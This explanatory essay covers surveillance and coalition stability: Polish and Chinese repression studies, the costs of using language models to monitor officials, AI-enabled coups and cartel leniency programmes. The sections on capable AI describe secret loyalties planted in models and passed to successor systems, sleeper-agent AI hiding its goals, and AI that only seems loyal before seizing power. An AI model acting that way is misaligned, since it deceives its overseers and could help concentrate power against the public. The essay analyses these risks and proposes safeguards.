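Whether surveillance provoked protest in communist Poland has been less clear since Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, corrected their 2022 study. They had used secret-police records to count the officers in each of Upper Silesia's 297 municipalities, and compared these counts with strikes by the Solidarity trade union between 1980 and 1986. When a municipality gained an officer, strikes there tended to increase.

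The police might have sent more officers to places where they expected trouble. To deal with this, the study used priests whom the secret police had turned into informers around the 1950s. These priests helped recruit other spies, so places that had one came under more surveillance. The Catholic Church decided where priests served and had no wish to help the police, so chance largely determined which places got a priest whom the police could turn. The method works only if those priests had no effect on protest decades later except through surveillance.

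In the original analysis, each extra officer raised protest by about 0.15 standard deviations. But it controlled for differences between municipalities, such as wealth and earlier unrest, in only one of its two stages. Correcting this reduced the estimate to about 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Hager and Krakowski point out that they have other evidence and that the corrected analysis uses few observations. Even so, the claim is now much weaker. The study also contains no evidence that surveillance prevented protest.

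The study's finding on "sabotage" held up. The government expected people to do unpaid "voluntary" work on some Saturdays, and many turned up, signed the list and did nothing. People did more work in places with more officers. This quiet shirking resembles a coalition member's secret cheating more than a street protest does, though the shirkers were ordinary workers with no share in power.

Dissidents' testimonies suggest why surveillance might both deter shirking and encourage protest. Many were angry at being followed. Some also wanted to show their friends that they weren't informers, and one went on a public hunger strike to do so.

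### The price of reading officials' messages

Suppose a ruler wants to read everything that 1,000 officials write or say on the phone, and each official sends and receives 15,000 words a day, including calls transcribed by software. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the *token*, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so those 15,000 words come to about 20,000 tokens. Suppose the model also reads 10,000 tokens of notes on each official's job, contacts and past conduct, and writes a daily report of 500 tokens on each.

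Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025 at a published price of 1 dollar per million tokens read and 5 dollars per million written. At that price the daily bill would be:

| | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and calls | 20 million | $20.00 |
| Notes on each official | 10 million | $10.00 |
| Daily reports | 0.5 million | $2.50 |
| Total | 30.5 million | $32.50 |

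That comes to about 12,000 dollars a year. A person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour a day for each official, so 125 readers would have to be on duty for eight hours every day, which would take a staff of 175 to cover weekends. If each earned 20,000 dollars a year, they would cost 3.5 million dollars, about 300 times as much as the model. Even a model ten times as expensive would cost about a thirtieth as much as the readers.

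These figures leave out the cost of intercepting the messages, transcribing the calls and paying engineers. A ruler would also probably run a downloadable model on his own computers rather than send ministers' private messages to a foreign company. None of this is likely to close a 300-fold gap.

Following up the alarms would cost far more than the reading. If the model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the officials each day, and an investigator needed two days to clear each one, 20 investigators would have to be on duty every day. Covering weekends would take a staff of 28. If paid the same as the readers, they would cost about 47 times as much as the model.

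Monitoring messages also misses a lot. Two generals can talk in a garden with their phones at home, or agree in advance that a remark about fishing means something else. An officer who has decided not to fire on a crowd may tell nobody. Serious plotters have the strongest reason to take such precautions, so cheap monitoring of messages would catch careless grumblers more reliably than plotters. It could still hurt plotters by forcing them to meet in person, which is slower and might be detected by other surveillance.

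### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from Chinese police forces that bought facial-recognition software. Police buy more of it after unrest, so places with the software could have more unrest than places without it even if it works well, and simply comparing the two would be misleading.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used the weather instead, because thunder, rain and other conditions affect whether people gather on a day when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. It estimated how much unrest would normally occur in each prefecture, a unit of local government, given the weather, and then checked whether less occurred where the police had already bought more AI.

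In a prefecture with accumulated police AI one standard deviation above the average, the effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller. When the comparison combined AI with high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other parts of local government, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run places. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about a half.

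The police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Software was apparently replacing patrol officers as well as helping them. But Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

Less unrest might mean that people are content, or that they are afraid. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines what local governments did with better information. The theory is that a government faces a few radicals who could organise a protest and many moderates who might join one. If it can't tell them apart, it has to keep the moderates happy with welfare and public services. If surveillance identifies the radicals, the government can arrest them instead, which costs less.

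Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national system that linked population records, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the petitioner's local police, who could send officers to stop the journey. Counties got the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that did not yet have it.

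Public security spending rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in counties whose prefectures finished the first phase early. Counties that received the cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year; the average county arrested 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the first phase was complete. Xu identified the early finishers from a list of about 40 prefectures that the security ministry had praised, and these may have had unusually zealous police. Security spending had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, which reduces this concern.

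By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. The police may have already arrested most of the active dissidents, or the rest may have learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which.

The same reasoning might apply inside a ruling group, though nobody appears to have tested it. A ruler who can't tell which minister is disloyal has to keep all of them well rewarded. If surveillance identifies the disloyal one, the ruler may prefer to remove that minister and reward the others less.

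There is much less public evidence about language models. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and correct code for a tool that monitored social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help drafting a proposal for a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. These cases are evidence of interest in such tools, but not of how well any of them worked.

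Most studies of surveillance measure protest by citizens rather than defection by insiders, and their results don't transfer easily to insiders. A protest needs many people who mostly don't know each other, so frightening a fraction of them may be enough to stop it. A coup may need only a handful of people who have known each other for years and already assume that somebody is listening, although the ruler also knows whom to watch.

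### Where to set the alarm

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that better software can't give rulers the control they hope for. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also accuses more innocent people, who may then turn against the government.

False alarms are the biggest problem when real threats are rare. In one example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are dangerous. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people. The police can ignore most of the alarms, which makes the system pointless, or investigate them all and make thousands of enemies.

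False alarms are a much smaller problem for a ruler who watches only his own officials. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 officials are plotting against him. A system with the same accuracy would catch nearly all of them and flag about ten loyal ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

Real software is unlikely to judge people's intentions that accurately. Suppose instead that it gives every official a suspicion score. Loyal officials' scores vary by chance, and the plotters score higher on average, by two standard deviations with weak software and four with strong software.

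| Alarm threshold (standard deviations above the loyal average) | Loyal officials flagged, out of 980 | Plotters caught by weak software, out of 20 | Plotters caught by strong software, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 17 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 17 |

The ruler has to accuse 155 loyal people to catch 17 plotters if he uses the weak software, but only one if he uses the strong software. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that he still has to choose a threshold, but they understate how much the strong software could reduce the harm that choice does him.

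Their argument that people adapt is harder to answer. Once plotters know which words or meetings raise their scores, they will avoid them, and strong software may become weak again. The ruler also has very few confirmed plots to learn from, and nobody can tell him how many he has missed. He may therefore think he has the strong software in the right-hand column of the table when he has the weak software in the column beside it.

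Mistakes are also more dangerous for a ruler when they involve senior officials. A government can wrongly question a shopkeeper without much consequence, but if it arrests a loyal general, the other generals learn that loyalty won't protect them. Their best response may be to act against the ruler before they are arrested too.

Having people check every alarm would help only if they did it properly. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by governments, including a policing platform in Xinjiang, China, and Sfera, a Russian facial-recognition system. It found that weak compliance by the people using such systems can make human oversight meaningless. Careful checking would also take up much of the time the software saved.

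Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of a government setting a threshold badly is China's rules during the Covid pandemic. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine someone at home. Anger at the controls grew until protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and the government abruptly dropped many restrictions in December. But the app measured the risk of infection, not disloyalty, and the protesters objected to lockdowns as much as to mistaken codes. The party also kept power and detained some of the protesters afterwards. The episode is good evidence that rigid controls can provoke people, but weaker evidence that surveillance makes a regime fragile.

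### The loyalty of the security services

Iran's government had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but they didn't prevent the protests of January 2026, which were the largest since 1979 and reached all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. It depended on armed men who were willing to shoot. East Germany's government had also depended on such men, but by 1989 it could no longer count on them.

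A security service strong enough to protect a ruler can also demand a great deal from him. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Dragu and Przeworski model a ruler who relies on security agents to stop opponents before they can organise. The agents can enrich themselves through corruption or by using their political influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power. The ruler can't simply dismiss them, because he needs their protection.

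Mielke's vote against Honecker shows how little a ruler can do when his protectors change sides. Saddam Hussein had replaced al-Bakr using the security apparatus he built for him. In both cases, better information about everyone else would have done little to help the leader, because it would have reached him through the person he needed to worry about.

AI would change this problem without removing it. In the earlier cost example, a few engineers could replace 175 readers, leaving a plotter far fewer people to recruit. But an engineer who could delete alarms about his friends, or read the ruler's own messages, would have a kind of power that no single reader had. The ruler could set up a second system to watch the engineers, but would then have to trust whoever ran it. Rulers have long dealt with this by dividing the work between rival agencies, though rivals who inform on each other also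 have a reason to invent plots.

Officers' career ambitions also affect surveillance. In *Bureaucratic Politics of Authoritarian Repression*, Thomson studied a reform in communist Poland that duplicated security headquarters, which created more senior posts. The change in officers' career prospects affected how much surveillance the police could carry out, even though it had nothing to do with how dangerous the opposition was. Officers will probably produce more suspects if the ruler judges them by how many they find.

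### False reports from frightened people

Rulers also get bad information because their subordinates are afraid of them. Local officials hide unrest when the centre demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate how well it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI may make this worse by making bad data look like precise measurement.

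In 2022, banks in the Chinese province of Henan froze customers' savings. When customers tried to travel to protest, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the health-code database would have seen a health risk in Henan rather than a banking scandal.

Software that reads people's own messages could free a ruler from relying on officials' reports, much as Stigler advised cartels to get prices from buyers instead of trusting the sellers. But if frightened people stopped writing anything critical, the ruler could mistake their silence for support.

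Police who stop the protests they can foresee may also be left with only unexpected ones. In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) show in a model that preventive repression makes protest less predictable. If the same is true of plots, a ruler who broke up every conspiracy his software could detect would have little warning of the next one.

Surveillance can even silence officials who would have told the truth. In Hubert and Little's model, holding *kompromat*, or compromising material, on a subordinate who would otherwise have reported honestly can end all useful communication from him. A system that read every message of 1,000 officials would turn up something embarrassing about most of them, including those the ruler was relying on to warn him.

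## Arguments about more capable AI

Every ruler described so far depended on other people to carry out his orders, however closely he watched them. Several writers argue that more capable AI could end that dependence, or let a regime keep its character after its founders die. These arguments are forecasts, since no country yet has armies, ministries or successions run largely by AI.

### Choosing loyal successors

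The economist Bryan Caplan started from the fact that totalitarian states, which try to control every part of their subjects' lives, have not lasted long. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" that he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he noted that Hitler's Reich lasted less than 13 years, and that the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He wanted to know whether this was inherent in such states or just luck. His argument, which appeared in full in 2008, goes roughly like this:

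1. Totalitarian states that didn't lose a war changed because less committed people succeeded their founders.
2. They couldn't shield future leaders from outside ideas without falling dangerously behind freer countries.
3. New technology could help them select loyal successors, and a world government would have no freer countries to keep up with.
4. A future totalitarian state could therefore last much longer than any past one.

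Caplan later put the first premise more bluntly, writing on Econlib in 2010 that Gorbachev's generation of Soviet leaders "just weren't evil enough to retain power".

The technology he had in mind was partly genetic. In a passage from the chapter that he quoted on Econlib, a ruling party tests its members' genes and excludes those inclined to think critically, so secret sceptics hardly ever reach the top. AI might identify sceptics more directly by analysing everything an official had ever written. Suppose that one young official in ten is a secret sceptic, and that a test before each promotion stops half the sceptics and wrongly stops a tenth of the believers. After five promotions, sceptics would make up only about 0.6 per cent of the remaining officials, but the party would also have lost about 40 per cent of its believers. However, a sceptic who has learned to fool the first test will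 probably fool the other four, and some officials lose their faith only after they reach the top.

The evidence for the first premise comes from a handful of regimes, and North Korea fits the premise badly. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and through two successions, next to a much freer and richer neighbour, without any of the technology Caplan feared. Most dictatorships also survive a dictator's death in office, as described two sections earlier. Caplan's argument is more convincing about regimes softening over decades than about regimes collapsing when a leader dies.

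Believers can also fight each other for jobs. In what appears to be his reply to a reader on Econlib, Caplan wrote that George Orwell "grossly underrated intra-Party factional conflict". Caplan expected such conflict to destabilise most totalitarian regimes. A test for loyalty to the party's ideas wouldn't detect an ambitious believer who wanted the leader's place.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page from a careers-advice organisation, applies similar reasoning to AI. It lists three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home and failed successions. AI might give one state an overwhelming military lead, find resisters before they could organise, and keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. But new technology could also help resisters share information. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per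 cent. Caplan, quoting his chapter on Econlib (2008), gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Both figures are guesses, and 80,000 Hours calls its calculation highly simplified.

### Goals that outlast their authors

Caplan's loyal successors are still people. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, consider an institution that wouldn't need any. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Their reasoning has four steps:

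1. Computers can store a detailed statement of goals, and the AI systems that interpret it, unchanged for as long as something maintains the copies.
2. People may learn to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it.
3. Such AI could do all of an institution's work, including making its own replacements.
4. If no outsider could destroy the institution, it could then pursue the same goals for millions of years.

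The first step, storing information without corruption, is the most secure. Suppose each stored digit has a one in 1,000 chance of corruption each year. With three copies, and a yearly check that resets each digit to the value found in at least two of them, the yearly risk falls to about three in a million. Later generations have read constitutions differently even when the text survived intact, so the argument also includes storing the AI that interprets the text. A fresh copy of that AI could judge whether the institution still served its founders' aims.

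The second and fourth steps are much less secure. The fourth assumes that the institution has already defeated its rivals or that they have agreed to it, so the argument is about how long power could last once somebody had it. It also concerns goals, which may outlast the members. Oligarchs could write their shares of the country's income into such a system, which would protect each of them from a partner who grew strong enough to take more. But if one of them controlled what was written, he could leave the others out.

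### Doing without people who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned with how someone might take power in the first place. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out their argument, which has three premises:

1. Rulers and plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom refuse to take part in a coup.
2. AI that surpassed the best human experts, combined with capable robots, could do these people's jobs.
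3. One person or a small group could gain control of such AI.

Some writers conclude that a small group with more capable AI could seize a country, even an established democracy, without the consent of the people who would once have stopped it by refusing to cooperate. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when some military commanders refused orders.

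Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to gain the control described in the third premise. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey him, perhaps during a war scare when nobody wanted to delay. The head of an AI company could build in a *secret loyalty*, so that a system appeared to serve its buyer but would obey the company head when it mattered. If AI had replaced the company's engineers, he could order it to pass the loyalty on to each new generation of systems until an army bought one. A few people could also keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to design weapons or break into military computers.

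Replacing people with AI is different from monitoring them. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. Monitoring might frighten them enough to cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, and AI might do the work of 90 of them. The table shows the chance that nobody exposes the plot.

| | 2% risk per person | 0.5% risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 13% | 61% |
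| 10 people | 82% | 95% |

In this example, replacement helps the plotters more than monitoring does, and the two work best together. A smaller group is also easier to monitor. If every member had to watch every other, a group of 100 would have 4,950 pairs, and a group of ten would have 45. The example's figures assume that people decide independently, which is unrealistic because one refusal can encourage others.

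Replacing people with AI also deals with open refusal, which monitoring can't. A general who won't fire on a crowd may not hide it, and with better information the ruler would only learn sooner that he had lost the general's support. But each person who remains matters more. If ten people share control of an automated army, one who changes sides may take a tenth of it along.

A ruler who replaces enough of his supporters with AI no longer has a coalition. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a new ruler could replace even the people who helped him take power. Potential supporters who foresee this have good reason to refuse to help him, much as Myerson's captains would refuse to fight for a leader they couldn't depose. They have the most leverage while AI still can't replace them, and they could use that leverage to demand joint control of any system that might later do so.

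### Before a power grab

Monitoring is much harder to use before a group takes power than afterwards. Forethought's policy paper argues that takeovers usually need secrecy, because too many people would object if they knew. Plotters must therefore check each other's loyalty without leaving evidence of the plot.

AI makes it harder to hide a plot in one respect. Many systems write out their reasoning and keep records of what users ask, and other AI could search those records for signs of a plot. Officers who used the army's own AI to watch their fellow plotters would create records that could expose them, like the lysine cartel's scoresheets. They could run a private model on their own computers and delete its records, but they would lose access to the army's data about one another.

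Plotters also have few safe ways to punish a wavering member. They can't put him in prison, threats may send him to the police, and killing him might start an investigation. If he has already informed on them, they will probably find out too late. In Venice, Doge Faliero was executed within days after his fellow conspirators talked.

AI may help plotters more by speeding up their preparations than it hurts them by improving monitoring. If the authorities have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a plot that takes a year to prepare, the plot has a 54 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI doubled the authorities' monthly chance to 10 per cent but cut the preparation to three months, the plotters' chance would rise to 73 per cent. Building an army has always been slow and visible, partly because it took so many people, but Davidson and his co-authors describe a company that uses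 automated factories to build a drone army before anyone can respond.

Some groups might gain control without a plot that anyone could expose. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described an America that still holds elections, but where biased AI owned by large companies helps choose the candidates and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy. Voters accept this because the state pays them well. Much of this could be legal, and someone reading a log of the oligarchs' messages might find nothing worse than lobbying.

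### After a power grab

A group that controls the state can make monitoring compulsory and enforce it with prison. It also leaves members with no domestic authority to report the others to. In the earlier cartel calculation, a cartel could hold far more members when no authority threatened it. Foreign governments, however, may still shelter defectors or support an uprising.

The new rulers can also monitor each other openly if the strongest of them allows it. Secrecy made mutual monitoring hard to set up before the coup, and that obstacle is gone. But the strongest ruler needs his partners much less than he did, so he may refuse.

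AI could therefore make existing dictatorships last longer without making new ones much more likely, or the reverse. Davidson and his co-authors want safeguards in place before AI can give plotters serious help, because a ruler who has already taken power can remove those safeguards.

### How far a ruler could trust AI enforcers

All these arguments assume that AI does what its owner intends, which is hard to guarantee. In 2025 Forethought pointed to demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. It also noted that developers could not yet reliably stop people from tricking AI into breaking its rules. A dictator would be unlikely to want AI enforcers that had hidden goals or that his opponents could trick.

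Copies of the same AI system tend to fail together, which weakens the reply that human guards are unreliable too and AI only has to do better. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, about 50 will refuse, and the rest may manage without them. If 1,000 robots run the same software, and it has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it refuse, usually none will refuse, but one time in 20 they all will, which a ruler with no human army left might not survive.

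People might still take power using unreliable AI. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that people could stage a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and hold power until the AI took it for itself. Doubts about AI's reliability therefore count more against the idea that a human group could rule for centuries than against the risk of a coup.

Even a perfectly obedient AI might obey someone other than the ruler. The company that supplies an AI monitor could turn on the ruler, as Saddam Hussein turned on al-Bakr, and the AI's secret loyalty to its supplier might be harder to notice than a deputy's ambition. The ruler could hire auditors, but they might have weaker AI than the supplier, or too little access to the system and its training data.

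A ruling group might try to keep any one member from seizing power by requiring several members to approve important orders. Forethought recommends the same rule for armies in democracies, so that nobody can stage a coup alone. In a junta, it would stop one general from arresting the others one at a time. The rule could therefore make an oligarchy more stable, provided its members trusted the software enforcing it. That trust may be hard to establish, since the lysine producers couldn't agree on accountants and generals would have more to lose.

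### Rivals with the same tools

If everyone has similar AI, the ruler's opponents can use it to plan, to detect propaganda and to find out who is informing on them. Davidson and his co-authors reply that access may be very unequal. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the best tools for hacking or weapons design. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become very large. Even if both sides have the same AI, governments have legal powers that their opponents lack, such as the power of the police to demand a phone company's records.

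The people who stand to lose also have to act together. Hadshar thinks nearly everyone, including many of today's elites, would lose if a handful of people gained control, but she gives reasons they might fail to prevent it. Events could move too fast, other crises could distract them, and they might not be able to tell a permanent shift in power from ordinary corruption. Some would also be getting rich. These reasons are plausible, but she doesn't claim to know how likely each is.

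The more serious objection for cartels is that, in the historical records, most ended because of new competitors, failed bargaining or legal action. Better enforcers of a cartel's agreement would leave those causes largely in place, and capable AI might make new competitors more common by lowering the cost of starting a firm. It could also make them rarer in industries where only the richest companies could afford the best systems. A ruling group that controls the army has less to fear from new competitors because it can arrest them. The arguments about very capable AI therefore apply better to dictatorships than to cartels.

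### Safeguards and their weak points

The most direct safeguard is for developers to train military and government AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers now provide. Davidson and his co-authors see several difficulties. Courts and presidents may disagree about what the law is during a constitutional crisis. An official could use AI to draft a convincing legal excuse for a coup. Some preparations for a coup, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal at all. If developers make the systems too cautious, users will press for weaker rules.

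Law-following AI also follows the law whatever its content. Southern planters wrote into law their agreement not to hire away each other's sharecroppers, so such an AI would have fined planters who broke it. A dictator who controls the legislature could use the same AI with few changes.

Buying from several suppliers is meant to prevent one company from controlling a whole robot army. Suppose there are five suppliers, each with a 10 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty to someone planning a coup, and a coup needs three of the five fleets to obey the same plotter. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that at least three have such a loyalty is under 1 per cent. If all five used the same AI company's system to design their robots, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent.

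But coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, because the rest of the army stayed out. If one disloyal fleet were enough for a coup, the chance that at least one of the five was disloyal would be 41 per cent, and adding suppliers would raise it. Independent suppliers help only if the loyal fleets would resist the disloyal one. Forethought also suggests a simple remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement, though whoever controlled it could also disarm the loyal fleets.

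Auditors could look for secret loyalties in a model's code, training data and internal workings. Developers could also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model and use it to check for later tampering, but this would not reveal a secret loyalty that was already there when the fingerprint was taken. Hadshar warns that such audits could merely change who is able to seize power. For example, they might stop a company's chief executive from hiding a loyalty in a model, but not stop a president from openly ordering the army's AI to obey him.

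Forethought's policy paper, written in 2026 mainly about the United States, concentrates on who can see how the government uses AI. It proposes that:

- agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records
- software flag suspicious behaviour to a special court or a committee of Congress
- government auditors get more capacity to check AI used for national security
- legislators and judges get good AI of their own

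It also favours better legal protection for whistleblowers. Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year, which gives it a regular opportunity to adopt these ideas. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already drawn Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

The proposals depend on the logs reaching somebody outside the executive. If only the president received them, he could see what every official had asked and which orders each had questioned. This is the one-sided monitoring that helps a leader purge his allies. Secrecy makes this a danger because much of the relevant work is classified, and government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the companies can't raise the alarm either. The current limits on autonomous weapons come from a Defense Department directive that the department could withdraw at any time. A warning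 to Congress would help only if Congress were willing to act on it.

### Agreements worth monitoring

Making all coalitions harder to monitor would also damage agreements that protect outsiders. Suppose AI companies agreed to limit their systems' capabilities and to raise the limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. A company that secretly trained a model above the limit would gain an advantage over those that kept to it, so each would want proof that the others were complying.

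The companies would also have to measure the right thing. If they based the limit on *perplexity*, for example, which measures how well a model predicts text, a company might stay within the limit and still make its model better at practical tasks by rewarding it for succeeding at them. The lysine producers had a similar problem when they fixed a price and then fought over sales volumes.

Strong monitoring can be dangerous even when it enforces a good agreement. In his 2008 chapter, Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. 80,000 Hours agrees that a body able to enforce global rules could fall into the wrong hands, but thinks the world may need one anyway, and says it doesn't know how to balance the two risks. Forethought sees the same difficulty in merging all advanced AI development into one national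 project, which could reduce racing and improve security but would leave nobody with comparable AI to check the project's work.

Hadshar prefers an arrangement modelled on Intelsat, the international body set up to run communications satellites. Under this arrangement, an international organisation would hire several competing AI developers. The developers could check one another's systems, and the organisation could replace any developer that broke the rules.

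Unlike price fixers or coup plotters, companies that agree to limits on dangerous AI can announce the limits and invite outsiders to inspect the results. The companies might still set the limits in a way that keeps out smaller rivals or lets them charge more, so inspectors would need to see how the companies chose the limits as well as whether they complied.

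## Rewarding members who report, and screening from outside

Cartel members can punish a secret price cut with a price war, but a price war hardly threatens a member who has already taken the cartel's records to the authorities. Many competition authorities have a *leniency programme*, which encourages members to report their cartel by waiving or reducing their penalties. Idowu and colleagues recount how MAN, a member of the European truck makers' cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel.

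### How immunity changes the calculation

Suppose a member expects extra profits of 30 from staying in a cartel, or 27 from undercutting the others now and ending it. The authority has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the cartel, even after it has ended, and would fine each member 50, so the expected fine is 5.

| Member's choice | Extra profit | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the cartel | 30 | 5 | 25 |
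| Undercut the others and say nothing | 27 | 5 | 22 |
| Undercut the others and report, with immunity | 27 | 0 | 27 |

Without immunity, the fine doesn't affect the choice between staying and undercutting, because the member risks it either way. Immunity removes the fine only for the member who reports, so staying is no longer the best choice. The cartel breaks up even though it would still have been profitable for every member. At the same risk of discovery, the authority would need a fine of more than 300 to make the cartel unprofitable, but with immunity any fine over 30 is enough to break it up.

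Spagnolo argues in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that this is the main advantage of leniency, and that only the first member to report should get the full benefit. If everyone who confessed got immunity, the whole cartel could confess together and pay nothing. When only the first gets it, each member also has to worry that another will report first.

Members keep records to check on one another, and they can trade those records for immunity. Firms keep them partly because they may need to convince their partners that they haven't cheated, according to research by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey that Spagnolo surveys. With a confidential auditor like Forethought's, members could still testify, but they would have fewer documents to back up what they say.

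### The American and European programmes

The US Justice Department introduced its first leniency policy in 1978. Officials had so much discretion that firms couldn't predict how they would be treated, and only about one a year applied. In 1993 the department made immunity from prosecution automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that wasn't yet under investigation. A firm could also qualify after an investigation had begun if the department still lacked the evidence for a conviction, and immunity now covered executives who cooperated. Applications rose to as many as three a month, more than half of them made before any investigation had begun. Since 1994 individual employees have also been able to apply without their firm, which gives the firm a reason to apply before they do.

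The European Commission started its leniency programme in 1996 with the same weakness as the first American one. Over six years it received 16 applications for immunity and granted three. In February 2002 it promised almost automatic immunity to the first firm to report an unknown cartel, and by June 2005 it had received about 140 leniency applications. Spagnolo got many of these figures informally from officials. Fines were also rising in both Europe and the United States at the time, so the new rules may not explain the whole increase. The Commission also reduces fines for firms that report second or third, which weakens the incentive to be first.

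A leniency application doesn't always make a cartel end sooner. Zhou and Gartner, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, studied 16 years of Commission decisions and found that firms often applied long after their cartel had collapsed. In those cases the authority can still punish the members and help victims claim damages, but customers have already paid the higher prices.

### Counting cartels that nobody can see

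A rise in leniency applications doesn't prove that leniency deters cartels, because a perfect programme would deter them all and leave nothing to report. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead studied how discoveries of cartels changed over time. He modelled how cartels form, collapse and are discovered, and applied the model to all the criminal charges that the Justice Department issued in cartel cases over 20 years.

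Suppose, for example, that each year 20 cartels form, 10 per cent of existing cartels collapse on their own, and the authority discovers another 10 per cent. The number of cartels will settle at 100, with ten discoveries a year. Now suppose a leniency programme doubles the rate of discovery.

| | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries a year in the long run | Cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
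| No programme | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Programme, 20 cartels still form each year | 20 | 13 | 67 |
| Programme, only 15 form each year | 20 | 10 | 50 |

In both cases, discoveries jump when a programme starts, because the authority is working through cartels that already exist. They return to their earlier level only if fewer new cartels form. In the United States, discoveries rose around the time of the new programme and then returned to their earlier level, according to the summary of Miller's results in *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014). Miller concluded that the data are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

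The same pattern could have other causes. Officials busy with confessions may have done less detective work, or the surviving cartels may have learned to hide better. Either would make the rate of discovery fall back even if no fewer cartels were forming. Spagnolo also reports that Brenner studied the 1996 European programme and found no significant effect on how quickly cartels broke up. This is roughly what one would expect, since the programme offered firms so little certainty, so it doesn't count heavily against Miller.

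### When the threat to report holds a cartel together

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can see every cartel, including those that no authority would have found. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues compared fines alone, fines with leniency, and rewards for reporting in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008). With fines alone, players formed fewer cartels, but those cartels charged higher prices. Players reported partners who had cheated, even though they had to pay a fine themselves, and the threat of being reported kept prices up.

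In a 2009 version of the study, leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. When players could earn a reward for reporting, they reported cartels systematically and prices finally fell. Excluding the ringleader from leniency didn't change deterrence but raised prices. Results differed between Stockholm and Rome, so the size of these effects may depend on who takes part.

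Spagnolo had warned that partial leniency could stabilise a cartel. Suppose several firms rig the bidding for one large contract and will never meet again. A firm that has promised to lose has a strong incentive to undercut the chosen winner, because the others cannot punish it on a later contract. The fine is again 50, but the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, so the expected fine is 15.

Without leniency, the other firms wouldn't report a cheat, because each would pay a fine of 50 rather than the 15 it could expect to pay if it stayed silent. If the programme cuts the fine for reporting to 10, they will report once the cheat has taken their share of the profit. Authorities normally annul a rigged auction and run it again, so the cheat would lose the contract and pay 50. It would lose the contract even if it reported first. The firms will therefore keep to a deal that would have collapsed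 without the programme.

A large enough reward solves this problem, because members would then report even if nobody cheated, and none could trust another's promise to stay silent. Spagnolo proposes using the fines on the other firms to reward the first one that reports. He has worked on these schemes for years and says his survey reflects his strong views.

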